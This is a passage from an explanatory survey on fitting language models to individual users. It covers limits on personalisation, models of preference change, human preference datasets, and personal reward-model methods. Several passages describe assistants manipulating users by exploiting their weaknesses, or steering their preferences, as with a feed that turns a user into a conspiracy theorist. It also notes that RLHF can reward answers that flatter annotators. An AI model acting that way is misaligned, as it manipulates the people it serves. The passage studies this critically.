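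Gârbacea's reply on manipulation is the least convincing. The objection is that a model with a detailed profile of someone can pick the arguments and emotional appeals that will work on them. She answers that making everyone use a system built for the majority also manipulates people, by making them more alike. To show that pooled models influence people, she cites a study in which heavy use of language models raised the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%. But a bland default that influences its users is very different from a system that exploits one person's weaknesses. Even if both are manipulation, the existence of one harm doesn't make the other manageable. Gârbacea says that the harm from refusing personalisation is certain and that its risks are manageable, but her critics dispute the second claim.

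The last objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn from. Gârbacea replies that some, such as preferred style, are fairly steady, that others, such as urgency, properly depend on the situation, and that better models can handle both. This reply works when the system can observe what causes the variation. For example, a model only needs access to the date to serve a user who wants different answers on working days and days off. The reply doesn't help with Alice, because a better model could predict exactly when she will ask for fast food without settling which of her instructions it should follow.

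### Personalisation within limits

Several of these replies depend on bounded personalisation, which lets a model adapt to its user only within limits that someone else sets. Kirk and colleagues proposed a version in 2023 that divides the decisions among three tiers:

- At Tier One, the company that supplies the model blocks content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material and threats of violence.
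- At Tier Two, that company or the maker of an application built on the model adds its own restrictions and requirements, for example that answers on contentious topics present several viewpoints.
- At Tier Three, users choose whatever they like among the options that remain.

No tier can override the one above it. A user may have a sarcastic assistant, for example, but not one that explains how to build a bomb. The scheme sets out who decides but leaves open most of what they should decide. It also gives suppliers of widely used models a great deal of power, because their limits bind every application and user below them. Kirk and colleagues call this both an opportunity and a threat.

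Gârbacea sorts the behaviours themselves into three classes.

| Class | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free to adapt | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise | The effects fall mainly on the user |
| Adapt with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable users, emotionally charged situations | Adapting could reinforce harmful patterns |
| Keep universal | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties | The effects reach beyond the user |

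### A user who wants no health warnings

A user's request that her assistant stop giving health warnings can concern style, safety-critical information or a sensitive topic, depending on what the missing warning would have said. If she runs marathons and is tired of reminders to see a doctor before exercising, the request is about style, and the assistant can comply. If she takes the blood thinner warfarin and asks which painkiller to buy, the assistant has to keep the warning that ibuprofen raises her risk of serious bleeding, because that is safety-critical information. If she drinks heavily and wants cocktail recipes without remarks about alcohol, her request belongs with the sensitive topics.

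The warfarin case also exposes a gap in the reasoning behind the classes. Gârbacea's principle is that behaviour with external effects must stay universal, but the bleeding risk is the user's own. Elsewhere she extends the universal class to content that could harm users themselves, without explaining how that fits the principle. If harm to oneself counts, adults can no longer choose to go without advice about their own risks. If it doesn't, one old setting could keep an assistant silent about a dangerous combination of drugs. (A question about a child's dose is easier, because the harm would fall on someone else.)

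Gabriel's idea of informed preferences suggests a better place to draw the line. A user who turns off all warnings with a blanket setting can't have made an informed decision about the ones she has never seen. But if she has read that mixing ibuprofen and warfarin is dangerous and asks not to be told again, her decision about that warning is informed. An assistant could therefore stop repeating warnings and lecturing when asked, but still mention each serious new risk once. It would have to remember what it has told her and notice when the facts change, for instance when she starts a new prescription. Under Kirk and colleagues' scheme, a provider could impose this rule at Tier Two.

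The heavy drinker is a harder case because she probably knows the facts already. For cases like hers, Gârbacea recommends transparency, user control and active constraints against reinforcing harmful patterns. The last two conflict, since a user with full control can switch the constraints off.

### When the assistant changes the preference

The drinker's assistant might also change what she wants. If it never mentions alcohol, she may grow more comfortable with her drinking and so rate the assistant more highly. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) describes alignment between one person and one system as a process in which both can adapt. The personal reward $r(x, y, u)$ leaves this out because it treats the user $u$ as fixed.

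Carroll and colleagues build the change into the mathematics. They write $\theta$ for a person's current state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and give each state of mind its own reward function $R_\theta$. The system's action $a_t$ at step $t$ can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world. Over $H$ steps, and leaving the outside world aside, a developer could then maximise any of three totals:

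$$\text{present: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t) \qquad \text{final: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(a_t) \qquad \text{initial: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(a_t)$$

The first scores each action by what the person wants at the time of that action, the second scores all of them by what the person wants at the end, and the third scores all of them by what the person wanted at the start.

In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. After a nudge she is energetic, and after being left alone she is tired. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energetic, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. The table gives the totals for always leaving her alone and always nudging her, with the better total in bold. No mixture of the two beats the better total.

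| Preferences used | Two steps: leave alone | Two steps: nudge | Three steps: leave alone | Three steps: nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | **20** | 0 | 30 | **100** |
| Final | 20 | **200** | 30 | **300** |
| Initial | **20** | −200 | **30** | −300 |

Diana's initial preferences always favour leaving her alone, while her final preferences always favour nudging, because each plan is judged by the preferences it leaves her with. If each nudge is judged by her preferences at the time, the answer depends on how far ahead the trainer plans, because the first nudge lowers the total by 100 and it takes two welcome nudges to make up for that.

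Two of these answers also depend on where developers set the zero for each state of mind, a problem the max-min method also has with groups. Subtracting 100 from both of energetic Diana's scores would change none of her predicted choices, but over three steps it would lower the present total for nudging from 100 to −100 and the final total from 300 to 0. Leaving her alone would then score higher on both totals. Only the initial total avoids this problem, because it uses one reward function throughout.

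Carroll and colleagues assign exactly the same reward values to the case of Bob, whose feed can turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more conspiracy content. Many people would approve of the nudge to Diana but object to what happens to Bob. A rule based only on the rewards and how they change can't treat the two cases differently, so someone has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate.

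Existing methods already make this choice implicitly. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time roughly follow present preferences. Ordinary RLHF is closer to final preferences, because annotators judge an answer after it may have persuaded or flattered them. Learning a user's reward once and then training on long simulated conversations follows initial preferences. This can lock people into those preferences. For example, a therapy chatbot fitted to a user with unhealthy thought patterns may keep encouraging those patterns after the user would otherwise have begun to question them.

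Planning over shorter periods removes only some incentives to influence people, since clickbait is rewarded immediately and the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule under which the system may act only if, in every state of mind the person could reach, they would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. This rule protects Bob but also forbids every nudge to Diana. Each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared either rewarded undesirable influence in some case or was so cautious that the system could often do nothing.

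Their model has no direct way for people to say how they are willing to be changed. Gârbacea suggests that systems could learn such wishes too, since many people would rather not end up in a filter bubble. Alice's first instruction was a wish of this kind, because she foresaw the request for fast food and asked her assistant not to act on it. That is a good reason to give the instruction extra weight, but not to make it permanent, because she may sincerely change her mind. Her new view should count for more if her doctor has told her she has recovered than if her assistant has spent months soothing her worries about fast food.

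## Preference records: how much people differ and what data is missing

How far a model should follow one person matters in practice only if people want noticeably different things from it. The InstructGPT data could not show whether they do, because most comparisons were judged by just one contractor each. Several research groups have since published datasets that label each choice with an identifier for the person who made it.

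### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. The researchers then asked each to hold six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something people around them would disagree on. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The top-rated model continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each later turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, and researchers can match each one to the rater's survey.

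Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of each between 86 and 89 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed more about "value alignment", which had a mean rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. These ratings nearly followed a bell curve, so roughly a third of participants must have rated value alignment below 28 or above 80. Some middling ratings may come from people who had no opinion or found the idea vague. Still, a developer who fitted every model to its user's values would be doing something many users consider unimportant.

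People's survey answers also poorly predicted how they explained their choices. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite model on the same list of qualities and said how much each quality had mattered to their choice. Those two sets of ratings were strongly correlated with each other (except for safety), but only weakly with the survey. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task might explain the weak correlations. One likely reason is that people can't choose based on a quality that every answer has. If all four answers are accurate, someone who cares greatly about accuracy will choose based on something else, such as tone. The ratings after conversations also bunched near the top of the scale, which lowers any correlation. Even so, a system that builds its user representation from a questionnaire should check it against what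 the user later chooses.

### Three uses of the PRISM records

Kirk and colleagues first tested whether different people start different conversations. They sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and estimated how age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth affected the choice of topic. Of these estimates, 11% were statistically significant at a threshold where chance alone would produce 1%. For example, older participants talked more about elections and travel, and people from every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did. But people from very different backgrounds often asked the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed among people who had asked the same question, so differences in subject can't explain all of the disagreement.

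They then ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others. The order depended on who was judging and the topic of conversation. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably noise, because the top ten models were hard to separate using random groups of 100 people.

The last study let a small group choose a model for everybody. Groups of 10 picked a poor model more often than groups of 100, and groups of men tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. In the US sample, groups of 100 white people picked models that were better for the population as a whole than those picked by representative groups of the same size, but worse for non-white participants. The most popular model in the US was people's first choice only 45% of the time when compared with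 three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect any single model to satisfy everyone. They may be right, but the 45% is weak evidence because no model gives the best answer to every prompt, so the most popular one would often lose even if everybody had identical tastes.

PRISM is better at showing that people disagree than at measuring how much. Its instructions pushed participants towards controversial subjects, where disagreement is greatest. All participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. The models were told to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings or tire the raters, which left little room for differences in structure or depth. PRISM collected all its data between 22 November and 22 December 2023, with the models of that time.

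### Answers too alike to reveal a preference

If two answers are equally warm, a user's choice between them doesn't show how much the user values warmth. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that answers collected in the ordinary ways are often too alike in the values they express to show which values users prefer.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers were at opposite ends of a value scale, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3. Most prompts used two scales drawn from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival"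 (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (personal autonomy).

In all five countries, people's choices varied widely on both scales. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, almost all leaned secular and self-expressive on average. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. Everyone else's answers were, on average, more traditional or more survival-minded than any model's.

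The 41% probably overstates the mismatch. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two scales, each person saw only about seven on each. Someone who picked at random among the three written answers would score 0.5 on average, which is the balanced point, but would typically land about 0.15 above or below it. Many such people would count as badly served by the models even though they had no preference. The main analysis also leaves out every case where a person chose Llama's default answer.

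The evidence about the answers themselves is stronger. Developers usually generate candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness. Sets of four answers made this way included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival-minded one 30% of the time. More randomness did not reliably help, since it varies the wording more than the values. Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model to write four answers together and make them represent diverse values, which raised the figures to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

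They then tested what a model could learn from each kind of answer set. For PRISM's prompts, they had GPT-4o always pick the answer closer to one given value, and trained Llama models on those picks. When the picks came from PRISM's original answers, which 21 models had written, the trained models expressed the value better than the untrained ones hardly more often than chance. They did so about 70–90% of the time when the picks came from diverse answers written by a single model.

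The dataset that followed, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly, whereas PRISM has one rater per prompt. However, diverse answer sets make differences in values more visible than they would be in ordinary use, so the rate of disagreement in these data is probably higher than in everyday chat.

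### Choices between images

The image dataset most like PRISM is *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023). Users typed a prompt into a web app, received two generated pictures, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one. The researchers found users through social media and did not pay them. By the time of the paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 choices. A later public release, *Pick-a-Pic* v2, has 851,293 pairs across 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

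Other people found these choices hard to guess. Friends and colleagues of the researchers who saw the prompts and pictures predicted the users' choices with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. PickScore, a reward model trained on the data, reached 70.5%. Taste explains only part of the difficulty, because a person who asks for a castle at dusk may also have a particular castle in mind that an outsider doesn't know about.

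The choices do contain information about individuals. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the anonymous user IDs to rebuild the histories of 631 people and estimated how much weight each person put on a shared set of visual features. For people with 31 to 60 training choices, personal weights predicted new choices with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for one set of weights shared by everyone.

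The Human Preference Dataset series mostly uses paid judges and prompts that other people wrote. For version 2, described in *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 50 labellers without special training in art and seven people to check their work. The labellers ranked pictures from nine generators and some real photographs. ChatGPT had first rewritten the users' prompts, many of which were full of fashionable style words. About 15% of the user prompts in the source collection named one artist, Greg Rutkowski.

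Each of the dataset's 798,090 choices is between two pictures. Ranking four pictures yields six such choices, so the 645,090 choices in the training set come from 107,515 rankings. In the test set, where ten people ranked every group of pictures, agreement ranged from about 62% to 93% depending on which two generators had made the pictures, and was lowest when the generators were of similar quality.

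Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, extended the series to 1.17 million comparisons. They added newer generators, better photographs and choices by users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Apart from the Midjourney choices, each pair had between 9 and 19 judges. The paper gives average agreement as 76.5%, up from 59.9% for version 2. (Every figure in Wu and colleagues' own table is above 61%, so the two papers must measure agreement differently.)

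But Ma and colleagues also selected for agreement. Before starting work, annotators had to judge at least 16 of 20 test pairs correctly, by a standard that professional artists had set. Training then used only pairs with an "inter-annotator confidence level" above 95%. If that means more than 95% agreement, any panel of 9 to 19 people had to be unanimous. A pair that splits the public 60 to 40 would then pass a nine-person panel only about 1% of the time. Filtering like this gives a shared reward model cleaner data by removing most of the evidence that tastes differ.

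Public voting sites are larger still. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, reports millions of anonymous votes across more than 50 models on LM Arena, where visitors compare two pictures without knowing which models made them. These votes are useful for ranking models, although the mix of prompts visitors submit can bias the rankings. They are much less useful for learning what an individual visitor likes.

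### Two kinds of shortage

| Dataset | Who chose | What they compared | Choices per person | Link to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants | Text answers to their own prompts | 19 (median) | ID and survey profile |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators | Text answers to set prompts and their own | 67 (median) | ID and some background |
| Pick-a-Pic | 6,394 volunteers | Images for their own prompts | About 150 (mean) | Anonymous ID |
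| Human Preference Dataset v2 | 50 paid labellers | Images for other people's prompts | About 2,150 training rankings (mean) | None in the training examples |
| Human Preference Dataset v3 | Screened panels and Midjourney users | Images, mostly for other people's prompts | Not comparable | None in the training examples |

Aligning a model to one person requires many choices from that person, even to measure a single trait. Suppose a user has picked the warmer of two answers in 60% of comparisons. With 19 comparisons, the median per person in PRISM, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so the user could still prefer colder answers. With 67, the median in Community Alignment, the margin is about 12 points, so the user may have no preference. Using data from similar users helps, but the system must first learn which users are similar.

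Paying people to provide such data is affordable for short texts. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so each round of ratings cost about 58 pence, including the time spent on the survey. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

Multimodal alignment can pool choices from anyone, so it matters less who made them. Collecting them is expensive because each judgement takes time and skill. People can compare two pictures in seconds, but comparing two three-minute songs takes six minutes if they hear both in full, and 67 such comparisons would take nearly seven hours. Video with sound is also demanding to judge. *VA-Judger* (2026) describes a dataset in which some pairs come from the same generator with different random starting points, so judges have to inspect picture and sound closely to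 tell them apart. Pairs from different generators would be easier and quicker to judge, but a reward model trained only on those may learn to recognise generators instead of quality.

Difficult judgements also produce more disagreement, and researchers often respond by discarding data. For *MER 2026* (2026), a set of emotion-recognition tasks, three annotators compared two descriptions of the emotions in each of 1,000 videos, and the researchers kept only the 380 samples with a consensus. In music, three people re-annotated 500 pairs for *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) and matched the original labels about 75% of the time, close to the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors. Both percentages count differences in taste and mistakes alike as disagreement.

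In March 2025, Yu and colleagues knew of no public, fully human-annotated multimodal dataset with more than 200,000 samples. The four human-labelled datasets in their table total about 147,000 samples, 120,000 of them from MM-RLHF, a collection of judgements on answers about images and video. Their count covers datasets for models that take in images and answer in text. For image generation, Pick-a-Pic and version 2 of the Human Preference Dataset each had more than 200,000 choices in 2023, and version 3 has more than a million.

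The shortage seems to have continued for answers about images. In May 2026, An and colleagues listed representative data for reducing hallucinations. The human-labelled examples were two older sets of 10,000 and 1,400 samples, while the sets labelled by AI models had about 80,000. The difference from image generation makes sense, because a judge has to check each claim in a long answer about a picture. Fitting a video or music model to individual users would face both shortages, since it would take dozens of slow judgements from every user.

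### Simulated users and labels written by AI

Researchers have turned to language models to fill these gaps. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, give two reasons why records of real users are scarce. Privacy and consent make conversations hard to publish, and users rarely say outright how satisfied they are. Their system, PersonaGym, generates the conversations instead:

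1. It picks a persona, which is a list of traits, habits and requirements for answers, and hides a random part of it.
2. A language model turns the remaining traits into instructions for a simulated user, played by another model.
3. The simulated user rewrites about half of the starting questions in the persona's style, and a third model plays the assistant.
4. A "distractor" model adds typing errors and other noise.
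5. If the simulated user is dissatisfied, it sends a follow-up. Otherwise the conversation ends.

The system labels an exchange a failure if the simulated user asks a follow-up question and a success otherwise. The simulation is built so that this rule is always correct. But real people also ask follow-up questions because an answer interested them, and stop because they have given up, so the rule would mislabel many real conversations.

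Ma and colleagues describe each simulated user as a dynamic preference process, but in their equations the persona's instructions stay the same throughout a conversation, and only the amount the user has revealed grows. Gao, Hadfield-Menell and Ma (2026), in *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models*, use "dynamic" for preferences that reach the model along with the request, so neither definition requires a user to change their mind. Both groups generated their data automatically.

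A simulated user also has only a short list of traits, and the language model must fill in the rest. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it will lean towards secular and self-expressive values when it does, although models can express other values on request. Only tests with real people can show how much this matters.

For images and sound, the usual substitute for human judgments is an AI judge. *CMI-RewardBench* supplements 4,027 pairs of music clips judged by people with about 110,000 labelled by AI. According to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), judges that work without a reference answer can favour a response because of its position or writing style. Checking only whether the final answer is correct avoids this bias but can reward faulty reasoning. Some researchers make bad examples by inserting errors into good ones, but reward models can then learn to detect the editing. AI labels are most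 defensible when there is a fact to check, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. On matters of taste, they replace the average preference of many people with that of one model and contain no information about the user.

### Causes, changes and second thoughts

Even a record of real choices doesn't show why people made them. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on 25 subsets each of PRISM and Community Alignment, and compared how well the models predicted a choice when it was in the training data and when it wasn't. In PRISM, the strongest influence on performance was which chatbot had written the answers. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of popular chatbots and to predict that people would choose their answers.

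In the English part of Community Alignment, the reward models were much worse at predicting new choices by people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's command of English or in the subjects they discussed. But almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, which Zhang and colleagues had added to include more people with less education. A personal reward model could easily learn a side effect of recruitment as if it were a preference. To find the cause of a choice, researchers would have to change only one feature of an answer, such as its tone, and have people choose again.

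A single session also can't show whether a preference lasts. PRISM's participants spent little more than an hour on the task. Someone who picks a blunt answer in March and a gentle one in June may have changed their mind, had a bad day or not been paying attention. Telling these apart requires records of repeated choices over months.

It is harder still to know whether people would stand by their choices after thinking them over. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who wanted human-like chatbots despite evidence that these can do harm. In Community Alignment, annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. One preferred an answer for its "measured advice" on a child's development. An explanation like this can help a model apply the preference to new questions. But the annotator learned nothing new between choosing and explaining, so the explanation is not evidence of what a better-informed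 parent would want.

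## Training experiments: fitting a language model to one user

The main methods for personal alignment train a shared component, usually on many people's choices, because a few choices from one user reveal little on their own. A system that has already learned how other people differ can infer more from those few choices, since it only has to work out whom the new user resembles. The methods differ mainly in how they represent each user.

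### What three choices can reveal

Suppose half of all users care about detail and half about warmth, and a new user compares a detailed answer with a warm one. For users who care about detail, the detailed answer's reward is 1.2 higher than the warm one's. For users who care about warmth, it is 1.2 lower. Under the Bradley-Terry model, users who care about detail pick the detailed answer 77% of the time, and users who care about warmth pick it 23% of the time. If the new user picks the detailed answer in three comparisons like this, Bayes' rule gives

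$$\frac{P(\text{detail} \mid \text{choices})}{P(\text{warmth} \mid \text{choices})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \left(\frac{\sigma(1.2)}{\sigma(-1.2)}\right)^{3} = e^{3.6} \approx 36.6$$

The probability that this user cares about detail has risen from 50% to about 97%.

The evidence is usually less clear, because a user who cares about detail makes three detailed choices in a row only 45% of the time. If two of the three choices are detailed and one is warm, the probability that the user cares about detail is only 77%. About 14% of users who care about detail would pick the warm answer at least twice, so the system would misjudge them. Averaged over all cases, a system with a perfect model of both types would predict a user's next choice correctly 70% of the time after three examples. A pooled reward would be right 50% of the time, and a system given the user's type would be right 77% of the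 time.

The result also depends on the questions asked and on how common the user's preference is among other users. If the rewards differed by 0.2 instead of 1.2, it would take 18 detailed choices to reach 97%. If only one user in ten cared about detail, three detailed choices would raise the probability only to 80%, so people with unusual tastes have to supply more evidence.

### Inferring a hidden user vector

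Real users don't come with labelled types. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, had a reward model discover the differences for itself. Their method, variational preference learning, works as follows:

1. A language model converts the prompts and answers in a user's example choices into vectors.
2. An encoder combines these into a normal distribution over a hidden user vector $z$. The mean is the best guess about the user, and the variance measures the uncertainty.
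3. The system draws a $z$ from this distribution.
4. A decoder reads a new prompt and answer together with $z$, and gives the answer a score for that user.

The encoder and decoder train together. With $C_u$ for the user's example choices and $\kappa$ for the size of a penalty, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C_u)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big) \;+\; \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

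The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the user's other choices, which trains the encoder to produce a $z$ that helps predict them. The second term keeps each user's distribution $q$ close to a shared starting distribution $p$, which stops the encoder from overfitting to a few examples.

To test this on language, Poddar and colleagues built simulated users from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One simulated user always picked the more helpful answer, and another the more honest one. Given two to eight example choices, the personal reward model predicted these users' choices with 76.4% accuracy, compared with 47.2% for a generic one. Both models used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. With four kinds of user and the much smaller GPT-2, accuracy was 61.5% for the personal model and 53.5% for the generic one.

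The first gap is so large partly because the researchers removed every pair on which all the simulated users agreed. When two equally common users always disagree, no generic model can be right more than half the time. The method tolerated errors in the examples. It still beat the generic model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the example choices, and matched it when they reversed half, which left no information in the examples.

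The encoder also estimates its uncertainty, so a system can ask the user the questions that would reduce it most. In simulated robot tasks, such as moving to a user's preferred place in a maze, this method gave the same performance with half as many questions. The language experiments did not include it.

In the robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues also trained policies on the personal rewards. They found that different values of $z$ produced rewards on very different scales, so they replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that outcome to others in the data. This is the user's own Borda score, up to a constant, so it puts all users' rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 but discards how strongly each user feels.

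### When the model ignores the vector

The decoder can also learn to ignore $z$. The text of two answers is often enough to predict which one most people will choose, and early in training $z$ is mostly noise. If the decoder stops using $z$, the reward model becomes generic, and the encoder can reduce the loss by giving every user the same distribution $p(z)$, which makes the penalty zero.

Kim and Kim (2026) reran the method on newer Llama models in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and found this failure, which statisticians call posterior collapse. They tested four kinds of simulated user and three penalty sizes, and no component of the vector varied between users at any penalty size. The method's accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter model was 57.1%, compared with 57.4% for a generic reward model.

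To diagnose collapse, they invented a mirrored user for each real one by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every example. In the detail and warmth example, three detailed choices give log odds of +3.6 for the real user and −3.6 for the mirrored one. The best guess changes sign while the uncertainty stays the same. Encoders that worked well behaved like this without special training, but collapsed encoders gave both users the same vector.

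Swap-guided learning makes this symmetry part of the training. Write $\mu$ and $\ell$ for the mean and log-variance of a user's vector, and $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ for the mirrored user's. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu')\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell')\big)$$

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and $\eta$ balances the two terms. An encoder that ignores the user gets $\mu = \mu'$ and pays the full first penalty. The method also allows distributions that are not normal, and lets the decoder rely less on the vector when the evidence about a user is weak.

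The collapse disappeared in every setting that Kim and Kim tested, for less than 2% more computing time. With four kinds of user, accuracy rose to 62.2%, about five points above the generic model. With two kinds it was 63.7%, against 62.6%. In that second test the original method had not collapsed at the same penalty size, and 91% of the vector's components varied between users, yet its accuracy was 62.7%. A vector can differ from user to user and still be useless for predicting what they want, so researchers need to check the predictions as well. (The generic model scored far higher here than in Poddar and colleagues' test of the same two kinds of user, so the percentages in the two papers can't be compared directly.)

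### Shared features with personal weights

LoRe, a method Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the personal part much simpler. It uses the linear design behind Kang's diversity theorem, with shared reward functions as the features and personal weights that add up to one. After training the shared functions, the developer keeps them fixed and fits only the weights to a new user's choices.

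Even a few weights are easy to overfit. With one function for detail and one for warmth, if the user chooses a detailed response once, the weights that best explain that choice are 1 for detail and 0 for warmth, as if the user cared only about detail. Bayes' rule puts only 77% on detail after the same choice. In practice, developers stop the fitting early or otherwise restrain it, but a single set of weights still doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is.

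*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines the shared reward functions with an encoder that turns each example choice into a normal distribution. Multiplying these distributions gives one distribution for the user, which narrows as examples accumulate. Each shared reward function has a distribution in the same space, and the function gets more weight the closer its distribution is to the user's.

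The method also makes predictions more cautious when the shared functions disagree. Let $m$ be the weighted average of the reward differences that the functions give for two answers, and $v$ their weighted variance. The predicted chance of choosing the first answer is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14. Suppose a user's weights are 0.8 for detail and 0.2 for warmth, and the two functions give differences of +3 and −3. Then $m$ is 1.8 and $v$ is 5.76, and the prediction drops from 86% to 73%. This is sensible if the weights express doubt about which kind of user this is. But some people care about both detail and warmth, and the formula is just as cautious about them after a hundred choices as after one.

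On PersonalLLM, a set of simulated users, the method reached 95.3% accuracy when tastes were most diverse, compared with 90.4% for a generic model and 89.0% for LoRe. On PRISM, where the choices come from real people, it reached 61.8%, compared with 60.1% for the generic model and 60.0% for LoRe. Its stated confidence on PRISM was also closer to its actual accuracy, with an average gap of 2.7 percentage points, against 8.4 for the generic model.

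The encoder also makes it quick to add a new user. After the language model has read the examples, Lee and colleagues' encoder finds the weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while methods that fit them by gradient descent take 83 to 114 milliseconds. Fitting by gradient descent can also generalize poorly to new users. PReF, one of the slower methods, scored 94.4% on PersonalLLM's known users but 81.1% on new ones, well below the generic model.

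### Learning a starting point that adapts quickly

Another way to protect new users from overfitting is to choose the starting weights carefully. Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One Adapts to Any*, uses the same weighted sum as LoRe but trains it by rehearsing the arrival of new users. For each training user, the system sets aside 10% of their choices and takes one gradient step on those:

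$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_u(w_0)$$

Here $w_0$ is the starting point shared by all users, $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the choices set aside, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The system then measures how well $w_u$ predicts the user's remaining choices, and adjusts both $w_0$ and the shared reward functions to improve those predictions. Training therefore favors a starting point that leads to accurate predictions after one step, which may differ from the one that fits the average user best. Users whose choices remain hard to predict get more weight in these adjustments.

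Cai and colleagues tested the method on 1,287 PRISM participants, half of whom were not in its training data. It predicted 64.9% of choices correctly, against 64.4% for a generic reward model. It reached 65.3% when built on a newer pretrained model. None of the six earlier personalized methods they ran beat the generic one. They also used a Reddit dataset in which 40 annotators compared summaries of posts. With 50 choices from each new user, the newer version scored 69.6%, against 67.8%. When the researchers removed the rehearsal and trained each user's weights separately, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below the generic model.

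The system needed only two shared reward functions, and adding more made no difference. Multiplying both of a user's weights by the same positive number doesn't change which answer comes first, so a user's ranking depends only on the ratio of the weights and their signs. PRISM's participants may differ mainly in one way, or they may differ in many ways that a few conversations each are too little to reveal.

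Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users was 37.9%, which is below chance. Cai and colleagues treat this as a sign that these users have unusual tastes, but luck could produce almost the same figure. If a model were 65% accurate for everyone and each user had ten test choices, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37%. As would be expected if luck were the cause, giving extra attention to users who are hard to predict raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth by less than one point.

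### Putting the choices in the prompt

All the methods so far produce a reward model, which a developer still has to use to train or steer the model that writes the answers. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) introduces few-shot preference optimisation, which trains the writing model directly. The method places a user's example choices, $C_u$, in the prompt before the new question and applies a DPO-style loss with $\pi(y \mid x, C_u)$ in place of $\pi(y \mid x)$. Because training covers many users, the model learns to infer a user's tastes from examples. Developers can then adapt it to a new user by adding that person's choices to the prompt, with no further training. In one version, the model also writes a description of the user before it answers.

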